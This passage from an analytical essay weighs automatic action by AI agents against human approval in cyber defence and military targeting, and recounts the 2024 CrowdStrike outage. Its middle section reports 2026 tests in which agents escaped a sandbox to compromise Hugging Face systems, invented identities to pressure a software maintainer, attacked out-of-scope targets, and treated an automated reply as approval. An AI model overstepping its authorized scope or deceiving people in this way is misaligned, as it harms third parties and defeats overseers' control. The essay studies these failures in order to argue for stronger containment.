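*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied severity by having AI models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of themselves, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action that didn't have to match the announcement. They chose their actions simultaneously from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a side's choice with a harsher one, and only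 that side knew it was an accident.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of actions.

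GPT-5.2's behavior varied most with the circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. In both of its all-out wars, it had chosen a lesser action, which the accident rule then raised to the top level. This may be the most useful result for thinking about automatic responses, because a state already close to all-out war has no margin for a malfunction.

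The study is weaker evidence about speed than it first appears. A deadline meant the game would end on a certain turn, not that the models had less time to think, so the results show how GPT-5.2 behaved when it faced final defeat. Payne also points out that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Each model's percentages are based on only 14 appearances, counting games against itself twice. The models were playing a contest that one side had to win, newer models have since replaced them, and no people played the same games for comparison. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared language models with national security experts and found the models more aggressive, but those models are now very old.

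One reply is that automatic retaliation could prevent a war from starting. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) that suggest automated nuclear threats may be more credible because a leader has less chance to back down. But having less chance to back down also makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

A better reply is that many automatic defenses give the other side nothing to retaliate for. Shooting down a missile over the sea destroys only the missile, and disconnecting a hospital laptop does nothing to the intruder's country. A successful defense may also reduce the pressure to strike back, since a navy has less to avenge if its ship survives. The escalation argument is therefore strong against automatic counterattacks but weak against containment inside one's own network.

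### Whether the delegate keeps to its terms

If no technical control enforces an agent's limits, its owner has to rely on the agent to obey them, as Eisenhower relied on his commanders to obey theirs. In several tests in 2026, agents exceeded their permissions. In all of these tests, the testers had removed safeguards that released models normally have, to measure the models' full abilities.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to find and exploit software flaws inside an isolated test environment. They could download software packages through an internal service but were not supposed to have open access to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in multiple test runs got out anyway. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories while looking for help with the test. Fortune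 (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's investigation report as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI replied that the actions were unintended and that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It said the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour. It conceded that it could have responded faster to some early signals, and promised stronger containment, monitoring, training and incident response.

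A second case became public in August. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a test in which agents had to attack a simulated network. The institute had given them live internet access to download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

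OpenAI (2026) replied that the agents had permission to attack only the simulated network, but that nobody had told them explicitly how they could use the internet. It said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation and stopping conditions. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said it planned to assess those transcripts, and AISI published an analysis of the model's behaviour in October.

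Clearer instructions did not fully stop GPT-6 Astra from attacking systems outside a test's scope. AISI tested the model in a simulation where no action could reach a real system. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others will install, against out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of runs. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally attacked others.

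GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Requiring an agent to ask permission is therefore not enough without a technical control that enforces the requirement.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the decision to doubts about whether current safeguards will be enough for future models. These are press accounts of internal results, so they can't be compared closely with AISI's figures.

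OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra more favourably at its launch. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites the company's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The results depend heavily on the test:

| Model | AISI, live internet | AISI, simulation | OpenAI's own test |
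|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs (21%) | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 runs (3%) | 6.3% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 29.2% | 0% |

The first column counts runs with any unsanctioned action on the real internet, the second counts completed attacks, and the third counts instances of going beyond the target. Although these measures differ, GPT-6 Astra looks much safer than its predecessor in one test and much more dangerous in another. An owner who had seen only OpenAI's figure might have trusted the model with far too much.

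A perfect score also doesn't rule out failures in use. If an agent breaks its terms in none of *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After 100 clean trials, the rate could be 3 percent, or six violations a day for an agent that makes 200 decisions a day. Showing a rate below one in a million, the limit for a nuclear weapon detonating in an accident, would take about three million clean trials. Those trials would also have to resemble real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

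Hard tasks seem to make violations more likely. In May, OpenAI's agents started looking for unauthorized routes after they were given training tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. In some of AISI's July runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though other agents broke the rules without being misled in this way. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants wishes in ways nobody wanted. The hospital could create the same conditions by telling its agent to stop an intrusion while forbidding it to touch the server where the intruder is. The agent needs a permitted way to fail, such as reporting that it can't contain the attack and waiting.

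Defenders of standing authority can fairly object that these agents had been ordered to attack something and had their safeguards removed. AISI also warns that GPT-6 Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs that it was in a simulation. Serious violations may be very rare. After four incidents in its own cyber tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no others as severe. Human delegates aren't perfectly reliable either, as General LeMay's plan to strike first showed.

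These objections make it unlikely that a defensive agent would break its terms in 29 percent of cases, but they don't show that its owner can rely on it to obey. A useful defensive agent needs the same persistence that led the other agents to exceed their scope. AISI concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". The evidence therefore supports external locks more directly than human approval of every action. An agent that holds no server credential can safely act alone on laptops if it can't obtain one elsewhere.

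### Buying time instead of delegating

The choice between a fast machine and a slow person matters less if the defender has more time. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) applies this idea to nuclear war. Winnefeld is a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of missile attacks. Under current plans, a president who hears that missiles are coming may have only minutes to decide whether to launch, and can't recall US missiles once they are launched.

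Winnefeld would add an option he calls "decide under attack". The president would order a response that starts a few hours later, although bombers would take off at once. If the warning turned out to be false, the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real and killed the president, submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles would carry the order out. He compares the results in four cases:

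| Warning | President's choice today | Result today | Result with a delayed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Launches | The United States retaliates | It still retaliates, at once or later |
| Real | Holds back, unsure | No response | The response goes ahead after the delay |
| False | Holds back, unsure | A close call | The president cancels the order |
| False | Launches | A nuclear war by mistake | The president cancels the order |

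The president could still launch immediately if certain. Winnefeld addresses the objection that recallable bombers already provide this option, replying that they are a small part of the force and rarely on alert.

The delayed order is itself a form of standing authority, because it takes effect unless somebody withdraws it. Winnefeld sees only one serious risk, which is that a false warning leads the president to give the order, and then either the command system is lost or the president is lost with no successor available. He considers that combination extremely unlikely, which it would be if the events were independent. But he also mentions that a cyberattack could cause a false warning, and an attacker who could do that might be able to disrupt the cancellation too. The proposal still seems safer than an irreversible launch within minutes, if the cancellation channel doesn't depend on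 the warning system.

Better sensors can give ships more time. By the horizon formula given earlier, a radar on an aircraft 3,000 m above the ship could detect a missile flying at an altitude of 5 m from about 235 km away, if it could pick the missile out from the waves. A missile flying at 900 m/s would then arrive 261 seconds after detection instead of 31. Even the distant headquarters, which needed 84 seconds, could approve a shot in time. This requires keeping an aircraft overhead and a data link working, and the Gettysburg's link had been failing for weeks.

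Strong defenses can slow a network intruder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with median times of 42.6 and 15.4 hours. The delay helps only if somebody is watching, and the simulation had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI agents responding. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, so a defender shouldn't expect the same hardening to delay an attacker as long next year.

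Other measures reduce what an intruder can do while a person decides. In an earlier example, an intruder copied 60 gigabytes of patient records in ten minutes, and the administrator needed 15 to respond. If the hospital limits unapproved transfers from that server to 10 megabytes a second, the intruder has copied only 9 gigabytes when the administrator acts. The limit doesn't require AI or a judgment about who is an intruder. It also slows legitimate transfers, and if the hospital exempts its nightly backup, an intruder may try to use the backup account.

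Backups limit the damage when a response comes too late. If the server saves a copy of its records every 15 minutes and no ordinary account can alter the copies, an attacker who encrypts the records destroys at most 15 minutes of new entries, although restoring the rest may take hours. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to keep tested backups and make sure they can isolate and recover systems while critical services continue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

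An agent can also have standing authority for only a reversible holding action, such as making the records read-only for 15 minutes so that staff can consult them but nobody can encrypt them. In the earlier comparison, with a 50 percent alarm, shutting down the server immediately lost 200 on average, and asking a person first lost 40.5. Suppose each hold loses 5, lets a later shutdown avert a loss of 90 instead of 20, and gives the reviewer time to catch 95 percent of false alarms instead of 80. Holding and then asking would then gain about 25 on average.

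Somebody must also decide in advance what happens if the hold expires without an answer. Winnefeld's order goes ahead, because silence may mean the president is dead. Oktenli's pause for military agents ends in an abort, because silence there more likely means nobody has approved the strike. In the hospital, an office laptop can stay disconnected until morning, but the records should become writable again after 15 minutes, because nurses can't work all night without recording which drugs they have given.

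## Actions prepared in advance for one-click human release

Pre-staging reduces the work left to the person, rather than giving them more time as a holding action does. The system gathers the evidence, selects a response, checks that it will work and loads it, so the person only has to release it. This is a middle course because the system chooses each action but a human still authorizes it.

### An isolation order in the queue

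Suppose the hospital's agent detects patient records leaving a server at two in the morning. It isn't authorized to isolate a server by itself, so it puts an isolation order in the night analyst's queue. The order includes the server's name, the suspicious log entries, a warning that the pharmacy's label printer will stop working, and a tested command for reconnecting everything. The analyst clicks "release" or "refuse". The times below start from the alert and are illustrative.

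| Step | Analyst does the work | Pre-staged order |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | 2 min | 2 min |
| Understanding | 8 min | 1 min |
| Decision | 1 min | 1 min |
| Preparing and sending the command | 4 min | A few seconds |
| Total | 15 min | About 4 min |

In the earlier example, an intruder copied 60 gigabytes in ten minutes. An analyst who needs 15 minutes to respond would lose all of it, while one who releases a prepared action after four minutes would lose 24 gigabytes.

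Pre-staging saves the time needed to prepare and send the command, but it doesn't speed up notification, since the analyst still has to be awake and looking at the screen. It also saves seven minutes on understanding the situation, but only because the analyst reads the agent's summary instead of the logs, and so may understand less. If the agent has mistaken an engineer's repair for a theft and left the engineer's work order out of the summary, the analyst will probably approve the action. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) argues that in research, too, whoever controls which evidence and alternatives people see can shape a decision without any formal right to make it.

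A prepared order can also go out of date. By the time the analyst clicks, the server may have taken over for another that failed. The system should repeat its checks at release and withdraw the order if something important has changed.

Software companies already sell something close to this. The Cipher Brief describes tools that find a flaw in a program, write a patch and send it to a person for review.

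### Targets and weapons in Maven

The US military prepares strikes in a similar way with the Maven Smart System, command software built by Palantir. All US combatant commands use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and it helped US forces strike thousands of targets in Iran in quick succession.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how AI models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box. In the public Pentagon demonstrations it describes, a user selects one of these targets, checks which weapons are in the area, and compares them by constraints such as time to strike. Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* adds that a recommender suggests the right weapon for each target.

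In that sequence a person chooses the target and then the weapon. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes a shorter one, based on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. Users can automate parts of the software so that once a person approves a target, the system completes the firing circuit from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet.

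Palantir says its software doesn't make decisions to use lethal force and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, which relays a Reuters report. That can be true whether people handle each step separately or release a prepared strike with one click, but the approval covers much more in the one-click case. If one officer picks the target, another pairs it with a weapon and a third gives the order to fire, each might notice that the supposed missile launcher is a water truck, whereas a single click leaves only one chance to notice.

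Maven also reduces the number of people involved. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven with 20 people to perform about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Most of those staff were presumably moving data, not questioning targets, so the loss of scrutiny is probably much smaller than the drop in staff.

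### Three designs and what silence does

Pre-staged actions can wait for a person in three ways, which differ most when nobody answers.

| Design | If nobody answers | Where the hospital might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on approval | The action doesn't happen | Isolating the records server |
| Release unless vetoed within a set time | The action happens when the time runs out | Isolating an office laptop |
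| Approval of a whole package | Nothing happens before approval, but afterwards every remaining step does | A cleanup whose steps must follow in order |

Release on approval still requires a human to authorize each prepared action. This protects against wrong actions, but nothing can be released while the approver is away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this problem in the company's coding agent, which by default asked for approval before every command and file change. A user couldn't start a large task and walk away, because the agent would soon be waiting for an answer.

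An agent that releases an order unless a human vetoes it has standing authority with a delay. Patriot's automatic mode works this way, with a delay of seconds. Suppose the analyst has two minutes to veto an order and checks the queue in time for 70 percent of orders. The agent then acts unsupervised on the other 30 percent. An intruder could raise that share by flooding the queue or disabling the analyst's pager. The hospital could start the countdown only once somebody has opened the order, but then, again, no order would be released while the office is empty.

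A package lets the analyst review the response as a whole, which could reveal harm that no single step would, such as isolating every laptop in the night pharmacy. But the more steps a package has, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each of 15 steps has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 percent. The analyst should be able to remove individual steps, and the package should stop if a step has an unexpected result. Otherwise the later steps run on standing authority that the analyst granted before knowing the results of the earlier ones.

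### Twelve requests a minute

Pre-staging makes it easy for an agent to produce more requests than people can judge. If twelve requests arrive each minute and each takes 30 seconds to review, they require 360 seconds of review every minute. Six reviewers could keep up only if they never paused and the requests arrived at perfectly even intervals. The hospital would need eight to leave each reviewer free for at least a fifth of the time.

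If only two reviewers are on duty, they have 120 seconds between them each minute, or 10 seconds for each request. If they take 30 seconds per request instead, they finish four a minute while the queue grows by eight. After half an hour, 240 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait an hour. Most of the responses will then come too late under release on approval, while under a two-minute veto about two-thirds of the orders will be released automatically before anybody has read them.

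Reviewers will probably speed up, and approval can become a formality even if none of them is lazy. Everyone can see a long queue, and the people waiting on it complain, but a wrong approval may never be discovered. Ten seconds is enough to read the machine's name and the agent's one-line reason, but not to open a log. If one request in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99 percent of the time and always has an empty queue.

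The same arithmetic applies to targeting. Sandboxx News puts Maven's capacity at up to 1,000 proposed targets an hour. Reviewing that many would occupy more than eight people at 30 seconds per target, or 167 at a more defensible ten minutes. The hourly figure is only the software's reported capacity, and commanders may never have approved targets at anything like that rate. Still, critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

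Some security managers have given up on this kind of review. Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, a 2026 opinion article, proposes that people audit a very fast agent's rules and limits instead of its individual actions. That may be the best choice where the number of actions to review can't be reduced, but it amounts to granting the agent standing authority. The article offers no data on how reviewers behave.

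### Whether people judge or merely click

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with seven or 10 seconds to look at each. After answering, people usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong was random.

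They changed their answer in 23 percent of cases. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. So a moderate background seems to make people most likely to defer. Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

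By the researchers' count, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials counted is close to the total for all easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests it includes rounds where the AI agreed with the person's first answer, leaving nothing to change.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but the cadets handled only ten requests. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst with a pre-staged order sees the machine's answer first. The researchers think the cadets' training helped, though they can't prove it, and the three years between the two surveys may also have mattered. If training does matter, operators may get too little of it. In early 2026 the Army was developing an eight-hour course for soldiers who will operate Maven, according to the U.S. Army's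 *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.

People who use coding agents answer such requests all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. It also reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and that 62 percent of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Users seem to rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent.

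The 97 percent of requests that people approve may all deserve approval, so none of this proves that people click without looking. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

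The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a hospital analyst would. Those who had already clicked through 50 requests may also have been less careful people to begin with. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making its checker the default for most subscribers. But the catch rate was only 13.6 percent, so even after a large correction, most of the dangerous commands would still have been approved.

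Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because an AI model graded the sessions and users may choose different modes for different work.

Users treat plans very differently from single requests, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some rejections surely mean only that the user wanted another approach, but they do show that people read plans. This favours asking users to approve a package of actions over sending them a stream of small requests.

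These figures also matter to anyone who, like Hermann of the Defense Information Systems Agency, wants to move from approved rules to automatic ones. If operators approved nearly everything, a long record of approvals is weak evidence that the rules were good.

### What would make the click a decision

The first condition is that the reviewer receives few requests. An automatic checker can decide the routine cases. If it decided 95 percent of the 12 requests a minute, 36 an hour would remain, and at 30 seconds each they would take one reviewer 18 minutes. The checker would then hold standing authority over everything it decided, so it should decide only on actions that are easy to reverse. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

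Reviewers also need to see the evidence against the action. Zheng and colleagues argue that approval is substantive only if the approver can inspect evidence and objections, request further checks, and has real power to override the recommendation. They add that explanations and confidence scores haven't reliably improved how well people and AI perform together. So "92 percent confident" helps the analyst less than "the backup company has an open repair ticket for this server tonight", which the analyst can check with a phone call. A separate program should search for such facts, because an agent that has overlooked the ticket can't report it.

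Refusing must not be harder for the reviewer than approving. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum requires a signed explanation for every refusal, and a queue with the same rule would push a tired analyst towards "release". The hospital could ask for a one-line reason for either decision and examine a sample of both. It also helps if "refuse" triggers a temporary safeguard, such as making the records read-only for 15 minutes, so that an analyst who is unsure can say no without letting the theft or encryption of the records go unanswered.

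Finally, the hospital can plant test cases among the real ones, as Anthropic did. These orders would look genuine, but a careful analyst should refuse them, and the software would ensure that approving one had no effect. An analyst who approves everything would fail these tests, provided analysts can't tell the planted orders from real ones. The hospital can also use the results to estimate *h*, the chance that a person catches a false alarm, which it otherwise has to guess. If analysts refused 80 of 100 planted orders, their true rate would probably lie between 71 and 87 percent.

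That number can change what to delegate. In the earlier example of shutting down a server on a 50 percent alarm, asking a person first lost 40.5 on average when *h* was 80 percent. If the analysts did no better than Anthropic's testers, asking first would lose 206.5, slightly more than the 200 lost by letting the agent act at once. A hospital that measured a rate like the testers' should take the shutdown out of the queue until its analysts have fewer orders to judge or better evidence.

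## The July 2024 CrowdStrike outage

Pre-staging requires a person to click before each action. Thousands of organizations had let Falcon, a CrowdStrike security product, load new detection instructions onto their computers without such a click. They had a good reason, since attackers change their methods faster than most administrators can review updates. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million of those computers. No attacker was involved. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) lists airlines, banks, hospitals and 911 emergency lines among the services disrupted.

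### Two kinds of update

The Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for attacks. Part of it is a driver that runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine instead of one program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a kernel driver can see programs start and files change, and can block malicious ones. The driver also loads early enough during start-up to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs.

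CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. The first was to release new versions of the sensor, which contained code. The company tested each version, ran it on its own computers and gave it to early adopters before general release. Customers could then install the newest version or stay one or two versions behind. The second was to send out Rapid Response Content, which contained patterns of suspicious behaviour for the existing code to look for. CrowdStrike sent these patterns from the cloud in "channel files" and did not release them in stages or let customers hold them back.

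### How Channel File 291 crashed Windows

Channel File 291 held patterns for detecting abuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. Each pattern followed a template with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare them with.

The mismatch did no harm for months because a field can hold a wildcard, which matches anything, so the code never has to read the corresponding value. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) and the root cause analysis together give this sequence:

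1. On 28 February, CrowdStrike released sensor version 7.11 with the mismatch in it. The automated tests used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in field 21.
2. On 5 March, the form passed a stress test and CrowdStrike released the first pattern. Three more followed in April. All four had wildcards in field 21 and worked properly.
3. On 19 July at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which had a real criterion in field 21. The validator, a program that checks new content, had passed it because the validator also relied on the definition with 21 fields.
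4. When Windows next notified the driver about a named pipe, the driver looked for a 21st value in a list of 20. It read the next position in memory, which lay outside the list, and treated the contents as an address. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.
5. The sensor had saved the file to disk, and the driver loads early in start-up. A restarted machine could therefore load the same file and crash again before it had fetched a replacement.

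CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. The file did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or Windows computers that were offline throughout that time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. This is an average of about 109,000 devices for each minute the file was available.

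CrowdStrike said it released the July patterns because it trusted the March stress test, the validator and the earlier successes. But none of those successes had used field 21, so the company had no track record with patterns that did. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering* criticizes CrowdStrike for relying on a validator instead of testing how updates behaved on real machines. That criticism seems right, since a single test computer running the affected version would probably have crashed within minutes.

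Microsoft's certification program didn't prevent the outage either, because it tested each new version of the sensor with the channel files that existed at the time. A file released months later could still make the certified driver do something that nobody had tested.

### What customers had and hadn't permitted

Administrators could keep their company's computers two sensor versions behind, so that other customers might discover a bad sensor update first. Those computers still received Channel File 291, the content that caused the crash, as quickly as everyone else's if their sensor version was 7.11 or later. CrowdStrike's review says accurately that customers had "complete control over the deployment of the sensor", but that control didn't cover this content.

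The company also stressed that Rapid Response Content is configuration data, not code. This distinction is reasonable for a programmer but a poor basis for deciding what needs permission, because the data determined what privileged code did. In Channel Futures' *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices*, IT support specialist Albert Sessa asked why companies could test Microsoft's updates before installing them but not CrowdStrike's.

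Withdrawing the file stopped new crashes but did not repair computers that had already crashed. To repair them, staff had to start each one in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. Staff who could not automate this had to do it by hand on every computer, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*.

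CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97 percent of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July. Those percentages include machines that never crashed, so they make recovery look faster than it was for the machines that did.

Repair takes much longer when every machine fails at once. Suppose a hospital has five technicians who each need 15 minutes to repair a computer. If 1,000 computers crash on different days, each is out of use for 15 minutes, and the hospital loses 250 computer-hours. If all 1,000 crash together, the technicians repair 20 an hour, so the last computer is fixed after 50 hours and the hospital loses about 25,000 computer-hours, 100 times as many. The rule given earlier for choosing between immediate action and human approval counts errors one at a time, so it would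 not account for this difference.

### Who paid

Delta Air Lines estimates that the outage cost it more than $500 million. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, while United Airlines cancelled about 1,500. The same file hit both airlines, so much of the difference must come from how each recovered. Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame outdated systems at Delta and say the airline refused their help.

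ITPro also cites an estimate of $5.4 billion in losses for the affected companies. Insurance covered some of these losses. In Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026), United says that seven insurers paid their shares and that it is suing an eighth for $5 million.

CrowdStrike chose how fast to release the update but bore only a small part of the direct cost. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, puts the company's expenses at $60.1 million and $117.7 million for the two fiscal years to January 2026, after expected insurance payments. Another $18.1 million followed in the next quarter. The total of about $196 million is less than 4 percent of the $5.4 billion estimate, though it probably leaves out concessions to customers. The company's market value also fell by $25 billion in 11 days.

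Shareholders alleged that executives had put "speed over everything else". A federal judge dismissed their suit in January 2026 because they hadn't adequately alleged intent to defraud, which is a separate question from whether CrowdStrike had tested its software properly.

Delta's lawsuit is more directly about authority. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike installed the update "without its knowledge or consent" (CRN, *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). CrowdStrike replies that the subscription agreement authorized it to access and update Delta's systems. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed most of the case to proceed, including the claim of unauthorized access (ch-aviation, *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*). She found Delta's allegations sufficient but did not decide whether they were true. CrowdStrike has sued Delta in turn. Both suits were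 pending in June 2026, and no verdict or settlement appears to have followed.

Delta may well have agreed to updates in general without agreeing to untested ones. A customer could avoid this dispute by writing conditions into the permission, such as requiring the vendor to run each update on real machines before releasing it in stages.

Passengers, who had given CrowdStrike no permission of any kind, have had less success in court. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit in May 2026. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that one passenger has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

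### Repairs and staged release

CrowdStrike identified six faults and had fixed or scheduled a fix for each by August 2024.

| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Nobody compared the number of fields with the number of values | The company's build software now does so |
| The sensor didn't check the length of the list before reading from it | It now checks, and no longer crashes |
| Tests always used a wildcard in field 21 | Tests now use a real criterion in every field |
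| The validator relied on the wrong number | It rejects patterns that use more fields than the sensor supplies |
| Later patterns didn't go through the sensor's own software before release | Every new pattern gets this test |
| Every machine could receive new content immediately | CrowdStrike releases content in stages, and customers choose when and where to install it |

The first five remedies prevent this fault and others like it, while staged release also limits the damage from faults nobody anticipated. New content goes first to a small group of machines, called a canary group, and then to larger and larger groups, called rings. CrowdStrike watches each ring for crashes, slowdowns and surges in false alarms before releasing the content to the next.

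Suppose CrowdStrike releases an update to 0.1 percent of 8.5 million machines, then extends it to 1 percent, 10 percent and finally all of them, at 30-minute intervals. If the company stops the release during the first interval, a fault like the one in July crashes 8,500 machines. If the stages advance automatically and the company again takes 78 minutes to react, the fault crashes 850,000. A crashed computer can't report its own crash, so the release software should stop when machines stop responding, not continue because no one has reported a problem.

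Microsoft (2024) applied the same idea to vendors in its security partnership, announcing that they must release all product updates gradually and monitor the effects. It also announced a tool for remotely repairing many machines that fail to start. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) describes a feature for restoring a computer to an earlier state as still in preview. Microsoft planned to preview central management of Windows recovery in mid-2026, about two years after the outage.

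Moving security products out of the kernel is a larger change. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft promised selected vendors a July 2025 private preview of the necessary software. With that design, a fault like the one in Channel File 291 should crash the security product but leave Windows running. The computer might then be unprotected, which is a greater risk for a server under attack than for an airline's check-in desk. CrowdStrike said in 2024 that significant work remained before a robust product could work entirely without a kernel driver.

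The web infrastructure company Cloudflare made a similar mistake in November 2025, when it changed a configuration file for software that detects bots. According to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*, the file grew larger than expected, spread across Cloudflare's network and caused crashes, disrupting web services for millions of people.

### Whether slower updates would have been safer

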